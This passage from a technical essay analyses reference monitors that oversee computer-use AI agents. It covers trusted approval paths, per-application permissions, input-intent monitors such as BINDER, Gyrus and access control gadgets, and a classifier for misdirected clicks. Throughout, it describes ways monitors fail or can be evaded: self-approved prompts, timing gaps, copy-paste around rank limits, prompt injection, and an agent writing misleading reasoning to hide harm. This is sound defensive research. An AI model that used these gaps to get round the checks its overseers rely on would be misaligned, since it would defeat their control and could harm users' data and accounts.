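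Limiting an agent to one application may also restrict it less than the user expects, because that application has its own permissions. An agent that can type into Terminal can run commands with whatever access Terminal has. Tsai observes that the override doesn't appear to include full disk access, but that an app could get some of the same data by controlling other apps. Apple is separately narrowing file access. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

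Security software can depend on the same permission as the software it monitors. Microsoft (2026) told customers in August that its tool for preventing data leaks on company Macs uses Accessibility to identify the websites, applications and files involved in a user's activity. From macOS 27, users can switch that permission off even when their employer manages it, so Microsoft had to adapt the tool. An Apple engineer explains in another forum thread, *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, that employers can no longer grant the permission through the older type of management profile in macOS 27.0, and points to a newer mechanism. The change gives people more control over software that monitors them. But a monitor that an ordinary user can disable is not tamperproof against an agent acting as that user, unless disabling it requires something the agent lacks, such as a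 password.

### A trusted path for approvals

If a monitor prompts a person to approve an action, the agent must not be able to click "Allow" itself. Preventing this requires a trusted path, a channel between the person and the trusted computing base that other software cannot imitate or intercept. The channel must let the system verify that the answer came from the person, and let the person verify that the prompt came from the system.

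Windows has long reserved Ctrl+Alt+Delete so that ordinary programs can't intercept it. A program that draws a fake login screen therefore can't keep the user from reaching the real one. By default, Windows also shows its request for administrator rights on a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can't draw or click.

A dialog on the shared desktop must reliably reject artificial clicks, which is easy to get wrong. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, demonstrated this in 2018 with the macOS prompt for approving the loading of new code into the kernel. macOS was supposed to ignore artificial clicks on that prompt, but when Wardle's program sent two "button down" events in a row, macOS treated the second as a person's approval.

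Feske and Helmuth (2005), in *A Nitpicker's Guide to a Minimal-Complexity Secure GUI*, built a window system around a trusted path. Each program draws in its own area of memory and has Nitpicker display parts of it as rectangles on the screen. No program can read another's area, and Nitpicker delivers each input event to only one program. To find out which program owns a window, the user presses a key that Nitpicker never passes on. Nitpicker then labels each window with its owner and dims the windows of every program except the one with the focus. A malicious program can paint a perfect copy of a bank's login window, but it can't change the label, because Nitpicker draws the label on top.

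Nitpicker leaves fonts, buttons, menus and window frames to the programs, which kept it to about 1,500 lines of code and makes Anderson's demand for complete analysis realistic. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a window system of under 4,500 lines for EROS, a research operating system. The design was also meant to trace each transfer of data to something the user had chosen to do. Under X11, any program can read the clipboard, whereas in the EROS design a program receives the clipboard's contents only after the user performs a paste that the window system itself can recognise.

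A computer-use agent undermines this design if its events look like the user's. The window system would treat the agent's paste as evidence that the user wanted to move the data, when the agent may have been following instructions in a stranger's post. The system therefore has to record where each event came from and accept approvals only from the user's own devices. This is possible with Wayland's portal, because the compositor can identify the session that sent an event, and with SendInput, because Windows marks injected events. It is much harder with a virtual mouse at the kernel level. A developer can avoid this problem by showing the approval somewhere the agent can't click, such as outside its virtual machine or on the user's phone.

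### Permission by application in current products

Google added computer use to Gemini's Mac app on 19 November 2026, three days after Apple's test version appeared. Google's announcement, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026), presents it as a way to automate repetitive tasks across apps and websites. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026) lists clicking, typing, navigating menus and filling in forms among its abilities.

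According to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026), a trade publication article, the user chooses which apps Gemini may access, watches a live preview and can stop the work at any time. Gemini also asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, but if the user selects "Always allow", the permission carries over to later tasks. Cross reports that Google warns in its documentation that instructions hidden in one app could lead Gemini to act in any other app it can access, and that Gemini can read login codes that appear in messages. A user who permits Messages for one task and a browser for another may therefore have given the agent everything it needs to sign in to an account.

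Anthropic's desktop app similarly asks for approval for each application. Microsoft's agent workspace, an experimental Windows feature that the company began testing in late 2025, instead runs the agent under its own user account on a separate desktop while the person keeps working on theirs. The agent's clicks then can't land in the user's open windows, and the operating system's ordinary file permissions can treat the agent as a different user. The separation helps less once the user signs the agent in to their email account, because any message the agent deletes is deleted for the user too.

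Permission requests also interrupt the user. Tsai quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without constant supervision, and complained that Apple had added more. Steinberger's test machine held no data worth protecting, yet still couldn't run unattended. Choosing applications in advance would reduce the interruptions, but the user would have to know which ones a task requires. As of mid-November, according to Tsai, an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had granted.

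### Metis and the rank of an application

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes software that runs AI agents and checks their actions, with a companion service for controlling the desktop. The service gives each application one of three ranks, in the order Read < Click < Full. It also gives each input operation the rank that it requires. Before passing on an event, the service asks the operating system which application is frontmost and allows the event if

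rank(application) ≥ rank(operation).

The paper's formula uses > instead of ≥, but this must be a slip, because with > no application could accept typing. The outcomes below follow the rule as Yu explains it.

| Operation | Application ranked Read | Application ranked Click | Application ranked Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer actions, such as a click | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Typing, key combinations, writing to the clipboard, launching an application | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

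If a user ranks a text editor Full and a terminal Read, the agent can write notes in the editor but can't type a command while the terminal is in front. If the operating system fails to report the frontmost application, the service blocks the input, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. But on the Mac, the service ranks applications it doesn't recognise as Click, so an agent can press any button in a program that nobody has classified. Ranking unknown applications Read would be safer, though the user would then have to classify each new program before the agent could use it.

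The frontmost application is a good guide to where typing will go but is less reliable for clicks, because another application's window may be visible beside it. If the text editor is in front and the agent clicks a button in a mail window next to it, the published rule looks up the editor's rank, although the click lands on the mail program. The Mac often uses the first click on a background window only to bring it forward, but some controls respond immediately. A stricter gate would check which window is at the click's coordinates. The frontmost application is an even poorer guide when an agent works in the background, as Gemini does.

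The service also caches the frontmost application for 250 milliseconds by default. If the terminal comes to the front 50 milliseconds after a lookup, the service can keep treating the editor as the target for another 200 milliseconds. A program can send a whole command in that time. Yu acknowledges this as a TOCTOU fault. Removing the cache would shorten the gap but not close it, because the focus can change between the lookup and the delivery of the event. A window system could close this gap by choosing the recipient and checking the permission in a single step. For much the same reason, Linux checks file access after it resolves a path.

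Yu's evidence for the desktop service is limited. Of the service's 304 tests, 297 passed, 6 failed and 1 was skipped, but the tests of the platform code were interrupted before they finished. The tests cover the ranking rule and failed lookups, but they don't establish that input reliably reaches its target. Yu also states that the service assumes the operating system correctly reports the real target, which places that part of the operating system in the trusted computing base.

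### All clicks are equal inside a permitted application

A monitor at this layer can stop any event that passes through it, and it can keep an agent out of an entire application. These guarantees are strong because they don't depend on reading the screen correctly or on the agent's honesty. The monitor's view, o(s) in the condition for correct decisions, consists of the event's source and the application that will receive it. With this information, the monitor can keep the agent out of the banking program if it identifies the real recipient, but it can't let the agent read email while preventing it from deleting any.

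Ranking applications by the kind of input they accept adds little protection. The Click rank excludes typing, which Full allows, but an agent can still place an order or delete a mailbox with the pointer alone. It may also be able to enter text. Metis requires Full before the agent can write to the clipboard directly, but choosing "Copy" and then "Paste" from a menu takes only clicks. If two applications are both ranked Click, nothing in the published rule would prevent an agent from copying an attacker's text from one and pasting it into the other.

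A window system can only separate what it treats as different programs. Nitpicker can run ordinary X11 software alongside protected programs, but X11 programs that share one X server remain exposed to one another. A browser raises the same problem for agents, since the user's email, bank and shops may all be pages in one application. The browser separates those sites internally, but a desktop permission covers all of them, so a user who lets an agent use the browser to buy a coffee maker also gives it access to the bank's site.

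## Inferring what a human user intended from clicks and keystrokes

Before computer-use agents existed, the software most likely to misuse a person's access was malware on their own computer. Malware can send the same network traffic as a legitimate program, but it can't press a physical key. From about 2005, several research groups therefore treated keyboard and mouse input as evidence of what the user wanted, and built monitors that checked for it before accepting an action as legitimate. The earliest monitors checked only the timing of the input. Later ones also checked which control the user had clicked, or what text was on the screen at the time.

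### Recent input as evidence

In *BINDER* (2005), Cui, Katz and Tan start from the observation that a person's input triggers most of the network activity on a personal computer, directly or indirectly. Malware usually runs in the background, where nobody clicks on it, so a connection that no input explains is suspicious. When a process tries to open a connection, BINDER works out up to three delays:

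- the time since the process last received user input or data from the network
- the time since its parent process last received either, counting only what arrived before the parent started it
- the time since the process last connected to the same host

The connection counts as normal if at least one of these delays is short enough (seconds for the first two, minutes for the third) or if a list of exceptions covers it, as it would for software updates. When a malicious program starts by itself after the computer restarts, neither it nor its parent process has received input, and it has made no earlier connection. None of the three delays exists, so BINDER flags the program's first connection.

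Cui and colleagues reported only preliminary results, in which BINDER kept false alarms to one a week and detected real email worms and spyware. BINDER raises an alarm about a break-in but doesn't prevent one, and it relies on the operating system to stop malware from inserting its code into other programs. Cui and colleagues also list ways to evade it. For example, a malicious program can open a window and trick the user into clicking on it, and can then send anything for the next few seconds.

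*Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) gives evidence of human input to the server that receives the traffic. A small program called the attester runs beneath the user's operating system and monitors the keyboard and mouse directly. Before an email program sends a message, it gives the attester a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. If someone has pressed a key or clicked within about the last second, the attester signs the hash. A mail server can check the signature and apply a stricter spam filter to unsigned mail. A security chip in the computer certifies the attester, so malware can't substitute its own. The attester has fewer than 500 lines of code, and all the software the design has to trust totals about 30,000 lines.

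The signature covers one particular message, but it doesn't show that the person wrote it. Malware can wait until the user presses a key for another purpose and then submit its own spam. Gummadi and colleagues accepted this weakness and limited the attester to one email signature per second. They had considered two stronger designs. In one, the attester would take over the screen and ask the user about each message, but they expected people to tire of the question and always click OK. In the other, the attester would search recent keystrokes for the text of the message and raise an alarm if the match fell below, say, 60 per cent. They gave this up because matching gets complicated when people switch between windows, delete words and type over them.

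A simulation of the design combined a month of recorded keyboard and mouse activity from 328 volunteers at Intel with traffic from real malware and a large collection of spam and legitimate email. The simulated malware behaved in the worst way for the design, saving up its messages and sending them when the person was active. Even so, the design cut the spam that gets past a filter by more than 92 per cent without losing any legitimate email. It also identified more than 89 per cent of the requests in attacks that overload web servers, and more than 87 per cent of fraudulent clicks on advertisements.

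This is a strong result against spam, which depends on volume. But a reference monitor has to stop even a single email that leaks a password, and malware needs only one key press to get that email signed.

### Buttons that the system draws

A click is better evidence of intent if the monitor knows what the person clicked on. In *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012), a trusted part of the system therefore draws the important buttons. An application that wants to take photographs reserves a space in its window, and the system puts a camera button there. Clicking the button grants the permission and takes the picture in one step. The application receives that picture but no general access to the camera, so it can't take another one later. A file button opens a chooser that the application can't see into, and the application receives only the file the user picks.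 Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 had already adopted this approach for choosing files.

Roesner and colleagues call these buttons access control gadgets. A gadget is useful only if the user sees it properly and the click is genuine, so the operating system's kernel enforces several conditions:

- The application can't draw on the gadget, and the gadget stops working if anything covers part of it.
- The gadget must stay fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds before it accepts a click. An application therefore can't slip it under the pointer just as the user is about to press.
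- The kernel draws the cursor while it is over the gadget.
- No application can generate input for another.

It matters whether the system draws the whole button. The EROS window system let applications draw their own copy and paste buttons, and relied on a trusted label beside the cursor to show the user what each button really did. When Roesner and colleagues tested this arrangement with 139 participants, 61 per cent said they hadn't noticed the label. When the label contradicted the button, participants were fooled 87 per cent of the time.

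Gadgets satisfy the condition for correct decisions by limiting the possible states. A click on the camera gadget takes one photograph for one known application, whatever else is on the screen. The monitor receives a subject, an object and an operation, as it does when a program opens a file, so it doesn't have to interpret the page.

Roesner and colleagues estimated the benefit of gadgets by reviewing 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Seventy concerned access to resources such as the user's files, clipboard or stored form entries, and by their analysis gadgets would have eliminated 61 of those. Of 100 popular Android apps they examined, only five needed permanent access to a resource such as the camera, location or text messages. The rest could work with gadgets and a few related techniques. Both findings come from analysing existing software on paper. The researchers also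 built a prototype, and adapting Microsoft Word to it took only about 145 lines of code.

A click on a gadget doesn't establish that the user understood the gadget. Roesner and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe game that uses location gadgets as its circles. The player's click correctly identifies the permission, but the player only meant to make a move. Gadgets also don't control what an application does with a photograph after receiving it.

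### Adding the idea to existing programs

Gadgets require developers to change their applications. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) returns to timing to give similar protection to existing Linux programs without rewriting them. It denies every program the microphone, camera, clipboard and screen contents by default. When the user clicks in a program, a modified X11 server confirms that the click came from real hardware and notifies the kernel. If the program then requests the microphone, the kernel grants the request only if the time since the click is below a threshold. A threshold under one second could wrongly refuse legitimate programs, so Onarlioglu and colleagues chose two seconds. They report no broken programs in long-term use.

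Overhaul can detect that the user clicked in a program but not what the click was for. If someone pauses a video, the player could switch on the microphone within the next two seconds. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are strictly weaker than those of gadgets. To compensate, Overhaul shows an alert whenever it grants access. The alert includes a picture that the user chose earlier, which prevents other programs from forging the alert. The user learns about the recording only after the program has access.

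Programs also pass work to one another, which complicates the rule. If a user types the name of a screenshot tool into a launcher, the launcher receives the input but the tool makes the request. When a process starts another process or sends it a message, Overhaul therefore copies the time of the last input to the second process. This keeps ordinary programs working, but it also extends the permission to more processes. Reineh, McDaniel and colleagues warn that cooperating programs can inadvertently forward a user's request to a malicious one.

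*AWare* (2017) raises a related objection, that a malicious application can exploit a click meant for another application by submitting its own request first. Under Overhaul's published rule, the malicious application would need a recent input time of its own, but a message from the program the user just clicked would supply one. AWare ties each request to the particular input and the on-screen control that prompted it. It asks the user to approve this combination once and reuses the answer while the combination stays the same.

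### Comparing the screen with what leaves the computer

A click on a clearly labelled button may leave out the most important details of what the user intended. *Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a user who sends $2 to a friend through PayPal. The click shows that the user wants to send money, but not how much or to whom, so malware could change the payment to $2,000 and send it to a stranger. Gyrus therefore also records the text on the screen and allows a message to leave only if it matches that text. Jang and colleagues call this policy "What You See Is What You Send".

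Gyrus runs Windows as a guest in a virtual machine and assumes that malware may control all of it, including the kernel. The hypervisor and a separate trusted system receive keyboard and mouse input first and control the final picture on the screen. But Gyrus has to rely on a helper program inside the guest to read the text in a window, and malware could make that program return false text. This is the strong semantic gap that Jain and colleagues described in virtual machine monitoring. Gyrus addresses it by displaying the helper's output to the user, who will notice if the text is wrong.

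Suppose a user writes to a landlord in Windows Live Mail, with the subject "Rent" and the message "I will pay $400 on Friday".

1. As the user types, the helper reads the text boxes through the Windows accessibility tree and reports their contents, position and font. The trusted system draws its own copy of each box exactly on top of the original. The user is now looking at Gyrus's copy. If malware makes the helper report a different address, that address appears on the screen and the user can correct it.
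2. The user clicks "Send". The click reaches the trusted system before it reaches Windows. Gyrus stops all updates to its copied text, so that malware can't change the message at the last moment, and asks the helper what is under the pointer.
3. The helper compares the answer with a signature, a short description of the application that a developer wrote in advance. This one requires a left click on a button named "Send this message now", with the "To:" and "Subject:" boxes at fixed positions near it in the tree. The click matches, so it counts as a request to send an email.
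4. The trusted system takes the address, subject and message from its own copies and stores them in a database as permission to send one such email.
5. Windows receives the click, and the mail program sends the email.
6. A proxy outside the guest intercepts the outgoing email, decrypting it if necessary, and extracts the same three fields. If they match the stored permission, the email goes out. If malware has changed $400 to $4,000, there is no match, so Gyrus blocks the email and warns the user.

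The comparison does not depend on timing. If the computer is offline and the email goes out the next day, it still matches. Malware also gains nothing by waiting for a click, because the click authorises only the text that was on the screen.

The user can't check text that has scrolled out of view, so Gyrus accepts a change only if it happens in one place and in the visible part of the text box. Otherwise it draws a red border to tell the user to look again. A long pasted passage remains a weak point because some of it may never have been visible.

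Jang and colleagues tried Gyrus with three existing malicious programs, which sent spam by email, by instant message and through Facebook comments. They also injected code into Gmail, Facebook and PayPal pages to submit content automatically. Gyrus blocked all of these attacks and let the user's own messages through. It added an average of 43 milliseconds to each click, a delay people would hardly notice. The tests show that the design works, but none of the three malicious programs had been written to defeat it. Jang and colleagues assessed that kind of attack only by argument, and concluded that malware controlling the helper could still send a half-finished message early or put the user's text to a different use, such as posting a comment under the wrong story.

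A more practical weakness is that each application needs its own signature, which a redesign can break. Jang and colleagues expected redesigns to be rare, yet they tested Gmail with a compose window that Google had withdrawn by the time they presented the paper. Gyrus also compares only what the signature lists. The published signature for Windows Live Mail includes the "To:" box, the subject and the message, but not copied recipients or attachments. Applications that encode their text in complicated ways are difficult to support. Gyrus also can't stop malware from stealing the user's login and sending messages from another computer.

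### When an agent supplies the input

Timing loses nearly all its value as evidence of a user's intent once software produces the clicks. If a monitor accepts artificial input, every request the agent makes will follow recent input, because the agent has just supplied it. If the monitor rejects artificial input, as Overhaul does, the agent can't use the microphone or the clipboard. A monitor inside a virtual machine may not have this choice, because clicks from the simulated mouse look like hardware input. Input from a person working on the same computer doesn't help, since Not-a-Bot would accept a key press in their word processor as support for an email the agent is sending.

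Gummadi and colleagues had already encountered a mild form of this problem with scripts that send email when nobody is at the keyboard. Their solution lets the user press a reserved key combination and enter the number of messages a script may send later. The attester can't know the contents in advance, and another program can pose as the script and use up the allowance. A user who allowed an agent ten emails this way would limit the number sent but not their recipients or contents.

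When an agent does the clicking, a click on a gadget is still far easier to interpret than an ordinary click. The system drew the button and fixed its meaning, so it doesn't have to work out what the click will do. In the original design, the click also shows that the user consents to the effect. An agent's click doesn't show consent, so the system would have to look up a rule or ask the user before acting.

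Suppose a stranger's post persuades an agent to attach the user's tax return to an email. If the agent selects the file through a system file chooser, the email program gets access to only that document, and the monitor can identify it. But the monitor can't tell from the click that the user didn't want to send it. If the user picks the file personally, the original guarantee holds again, but the agent has to interrupt the user.

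Some conditions on gadgets, such as the 200-millisecond delay, would need to change. The delay gives a person time to react to a new button, but an agent may take several seconds between looking at the screen and clicking. Gadgets work most naturally for things the operating system controls, such as the camera, the clipboard and files. Roesner and colleagues allow applications to offer their own gadgets, so a shop could provide a standard "Place order" gadget, but the monitor would then have to trust the shop to charge the amount shown.

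Gyrus's comparison of what is on the screen with what the computer sends can also be used with an agent, but without a person watching, a match doesn't show that the user wanted to send it. In the GitHub attack on Operator, the agent enters the user's private email address on the attacker's site. The comparison would find nothing wrong, because the address on the screen matches the one in the request. It would still catch a malicious page that displays one payment amount and submits another, or malware that alters the agent's email on its way out.

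Gyrus also depends on the user to notice when the helper reports the wrong text. An agent could compare the screen with what it meant to type, but a monitor can't rely on an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions. The monitor can instead keep its own record of what the agent typed. The keystroke matching that Gummadi and colleagues abandoned is more practical with an agent, because an agent often enters a whole passage with a single typing action, while a person types, deletes and switches windows. The monitor could compare that passage with the outgoing message, although automatic corrections and later edits would still complicate the match. A match would show only that the application sent what the agent wrote.

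Many harmful actions involve no typed text. When an agent clicks "Delete", the request to the server may contain only a message number that never appeared on the screen. The checkout page shows the price of the coffee maker, but the shop put it there, and Gyrus copies only the boxes that a user can edit.

To check an agent's action against the user's wishes, the monitor needs a reference from the user that the agent can't change. The spending limit in Meng and colleagues' system is one example. Because the limit was set in advance, the monitor doesn't have to treat the agent's click as evidence of what the user wanted. A developer can also derive such rules from the task the user typed. Where no rule covers an action, the monitor can show the user the recipient and the full message over a trusted path, and release only a message that matches what the user approved. The approval is then the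 evidence of intent, and a comparison like the one in Gyrus ensures that nothing changes the message afterwards.

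## Identifying what a click will activate from the screen or the accessibility tree

A rule such as "ask me before any purchase" works only if the monitor recognises a click on "Place order" before the click takes effect. The window system can identify the application that will receive the click, but the application determines which control is under the pointer. The monitor therefore has to identify the control at the click's coordinates from the screen or from information the application provides.

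### Four kinds of evidence

Before looking up the control under a click, the monitor has to convert the click's coordinates to display coordinates, because agents often work from a reduced screenshot. A click at (512, 742) on a half-size screenshot lands at (1024, 1484) on the display, so a monitor that skips the conversion inspects the wrong control.

The monitor can crop a small image around the pointer and classify it, or use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words in it. Both methods work with any application that appears on the screen. But an image doesn't reliably show whether a button is enabled, or whether a transparent element on top of it will receive the click.

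The accessibility tree contains more information about what a click will activate than the screen does. Its entries can record an element's type (such as button or checkbox), current state and position, according to *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced a set of desktop tasks for testing agents. Windows, macOS and Linux have different interfaces to the tree, which a monitor can use to look up the element at a given point.

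On the web, the browser also holds a tree of all the elements in the page's code. A monitor inside the browser can look up the topmost element under the pointer, which reveals a transparent overlay, and can find which form a button belongs to. This tree is bulky, though. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single "Total Weight (kg)" field that took more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines in a snapshot of the accessibility tree.

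| Evidence | Who supplies it | How it can be missing or wrong | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image around the pointer | The application draws it and the operating system captures it | Small icons look alike | A page can draw a copy of any button |
| Text in the image | The application draws it and OCR software reads it | Many icons have no text, and OCR misreads faint or unusual lettering | Ordinary content can look like a label |
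| Accessibility tree | The application or browser, using labels from the developer | Labels may be absent or out of date, and custom-drawn areas may have no entries | A label can differ from the visible text |
| Page structure | The website, through the browser | A page can draw a whole workspace as one element | An innocent-looking element can run code that places an order |

Missing labels are common. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined interface datasets that developers use to build agents. In the newer dataset, about 43 per cent of the elements that needed a description had none. The figure for input controls was 73 per cent, or 69 per cent if hint text counts as a name. A screen reader can sometimes find a name in a nearby label or in text inside the element, so not all of these controls are nameless. But a monitor that relied on the tree alone and refused every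 unnamed control would block a lot of legitimate work.

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) explains that both the accessibility tree and the screenshot can contain things that a person looking at the display wouldn't notice. An agent and a monitor can therefore agree about what a control is when the user would describe it differently.

### Merging the evidence and recording where it came from

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes Tactile, a software layer that combines these kinds of evidence for desktop agents. It is designed to help agents act reliably rather than to enforce a policy, but a monitor has to solve much the same problem.

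1. It collects elements from the accessibility tree and, if the agent requests them, lines of text from OCR and regions of the screenshot.
2. It converts all their positions to one coordinate system.
3. It merges items that seem to describe the same control. If the word "Send" overlaps a button in the tree, the two become one candidate with two sources. Words inside a custom-drawn area remain a separate candidate, with a position but no known state.
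4. It ranks the candidates by properties such as visibility and the quality of their names, and gives the agent a short list. Each candidate keeps a record of its sources, and the full observation goes into a log.
5. After the agent acts, Tactile observes the application again and looks for evidence that the action worked.

If a button supports the accessibility interface's "press" command, Tactile uses that instead of moving the pointer. The command refers to a particular control, so a small error in the coordinates can't send it to a neighbouring one. A monitor then receives the control and the operation, but "press" indicates no more than "click" about what the button will do.

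The record of sources would let a monitor apply stricter rules. For example, it could accept a button as "Cancel" only if the visible text and the label in the tree agree. If they conflict, it could ask the user. Liu, Zhong and Shi list stronger consistency checks like this as future work. A monitor also shouldn't depend on Tactile's short list, because the ranking can leave out an element that later matters. In one test, Zoom exposed 412 elements after the agent opened the scheduling dialog. The monitor could avoid the ranking by looking up the element under the pointer directly.

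Tactile's tests measured how often agents completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that Tactile identifies controls correctly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 50.0 per cent of a set of Mac tasks with Tactile and 41.1 per cent without it. The gain was about 10 percentage points where applications supplied useful accessibility data and under 6 points elsewhere. A second comparison, which covered four agents and 96 tasks, is less convincing because it took the best result for each task from three settings, including the baseline, so chance alone could have raised the score.

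### The visual confused deputy

An access check can approve a harmful action if the program making the request has been misled about what the request refers to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare that had permission to update the system's billing file and also let users name a file for its debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to it and let the compiler overwrite the billing records. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, identify two sources of authority in this case, the user's and the compiler's own. The compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had chosen.

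In March 2026, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, applied the idea to computer-use agents. An agent usually has permission to press every button on the screen, and its reading of the screenshot determines which one it presses. Let s′ be the screenshot as the model perceives it and a = f(s′) the click the model produces. The click's coordinates belong to some control on the real display, e_actual, while the model meant to click e_perceived. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

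e_actual ≠ e_perceived.

They identify three causes:

- **Grounding errors.** Grounding means finding the point on the screen that matches a description. The model may simply choose the wrong point.
- **Tampering.** Compromised software between the display and the model can alter the picture, so that the model sees a harmless control where a dangerous one really is.
- **Races.** The screen can change after the screenshot and before the click.

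A monitor needs its own screenshot, taken directly from the display, in case the agent's screenshot has been tampered with. If the monitor checks the same altered screenshot as the agent, it will reach the same wrong conclusion, and a log that stores only that screenshot will look consistent afterwards.

The definition counts even a harmless slip onto a neighbouring menu item as an event, but it excludes attacks in which the agent clicks the controls it meant to click. Identifying controls correctly therefore doesn't prevent prompt injection. In the GitHub attack on Operator, for example, the agent followed a stranger's instructions, yet e_actual and e_perceived were the same.

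### How often agents click the wrong control

Liu, He and colleagues consider grounding errors the dominant cause, and state that 56.7 per cent of agents' actions miss their intended target. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for this figure, but seem to have misread it. *OSWorld-MCP* measured how many whole tasks agents completed. The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3 per cent within 50 steps, which leaves 56.7 per cent of tasks unfinished or wrong. An agent can fail a task without misplacing a click, for example by following a bad plan. It can also miss a button, notice and try again.

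Grounding tests measure misplaced clicks more directly. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model has to point to a described control in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. The best model scored 18.9 per cent when *ScreenSpot Pro* introduced the test. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 93.2 per cent for Astra.

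Agents also complete far more tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent and the top agent at 90.2 per cent in August 2026, although its setup differs from the one Jia and colleagues used.

These results weaken the prediction by Liu, He and colleagues that grounding errors would persist for the foreseeable future. A check is still necessary, because a score of 92.7 per cent means about one miss in 14 attempts on crowded professional screens. Cheaper models, which a developer might prefer for a monitor that has to inspect every click, are much less accurate. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL found only 14.1 per cent of the icons it was asked for in computer-aided design software, or 40.6 per cent with a method that guides it to zoom in.

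### A classifier with two channels

To catch misdirected clicks, Liu, He and colleagues built a classifier that runs outside the agent. It holds each click while it examines the control and the agent's explanation:

1. The image channel cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the pointer. A small model converts it into a list of numbers, and the classifier compares this list with those of reference images, some restricted and some permitted.
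2. The text channel does the same with the agent's written reasoning. Its main set of references has ten dangerous descriptions, such as "disable the system firewall protection", and ten safe ones.
3. The classifier blocks the click if either channel finds it restricted.

In each channel, the closest reference decides. If R is the set of restricted examples and P the set of permitted ones, the channel flags an input x when

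max cos(x, r) over r in R > max cos(x, p) over p in P,

where cos measures how similar two lists of numbers are. Both checks together take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, far less than the agent's own model needs to choose a click.

The largest test of grounding errors used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. For each one, Liu, He and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, making 1,040 cases. They got the best result by letting the image channel decide and the text channel only add blocks. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

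| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 780 wrong clicks | 682 | 98 |
| 260 correct clicks | 29 | 231 |

The classifier missed 12.6 per cent of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2 per cent of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 2 × 682 / (2 × 682 + 29 + 98) = 0.915, where 1 would be perfect. The image channel alone was right in 84.5 per cent of cases, but its accuracy ranged from 98 per cent in Photoshop to 75 per cent in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, where many small toolbar icons look alike.

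The F1 score overstates how practical the classifier would be with a good agent, because three quarters of the clicks in the test were wrong. If only 1 click in 100 were wrong, then out of 10,000 clicks the classifier would block about 87 of the 100 wrong ones and roughly 1,100 correct ones. About one block in 14 would be justified, and a user who had to review them all would soon stop reading carefully.

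Many dangerous actions also use ordinary buttons. Liu, He and colleagues tested 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" or "Run", half of them dangerous. The image channel caught none of the ten dangerous clicks. The text channel classified all 20 correctly, but the agent's reasoning openly described the danger, as in "Sending stolen API keys to external server". This shows that the text channel can detect an admission of harm, which is much easier than detecting harm without one. An agent following an attacker's instructions may believe, or falsely write, that it is sending a routine report. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

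In another test, based on 13 scenarios from the safety benchmark OS-Harm, the classifier blocked all seven harmful clicks and allowed four of the six safe ones. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven was a genuine mismatch, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" but was about to click "Install Now". The classifier blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, regardless of what the agent was doing with them. It also blocked a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had requested, since those buttons look the same in harmful and harmless uses. A monitor that has only the button to go on therefore doesn't meet the condition for correct decisions. Doubling the number of text references it used as examples didn't help, as the classifier then allowed only three of the six safe actions.

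They list four things that their defence does not guarantee:

- It doesn't detect harm in typed text, such as the body of an email or a terminal command.
- It judges each click separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of clicks that look safe one at a time.
- It isn't designed to withstand an attacker who crafts inputs to fool the classifier.
- It recognises only the kinds of controls and intentions that its reference examples cover.

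### A miss rate of 1 per cent over 500 clicks

A better classifier might miss far fewer than 12.6 per cent. If a monitor misidentified the control in 1 per cent of cases, it would still get an average of five wrong in every 500 clicks with lasting consequences. OSWorld 2.0, a test built from long tasks, allows an agent 500 steps per task by default, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Only some of those steps have lasting consequences, so an agent might need several tasks to make 500 such clicks.

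The monitor will make five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

An accidental misclick gets through only if the agent chooses the wrong control and the monitor fails to notice. Suppose the agent misses 7.3 per cent of the time, as Astra did on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the monitor fails 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both fail together on 0.073 per cent of clicks, and the chance of at least one misclick getting through in 500 clicks is about 31 per cent. In practice the errors will probably overlap, because a tiny icon that confuses the agent may well confuse the monitor too. A monitor that misreads an icon in an accounting program will also probably misread it every time the agent uses it.

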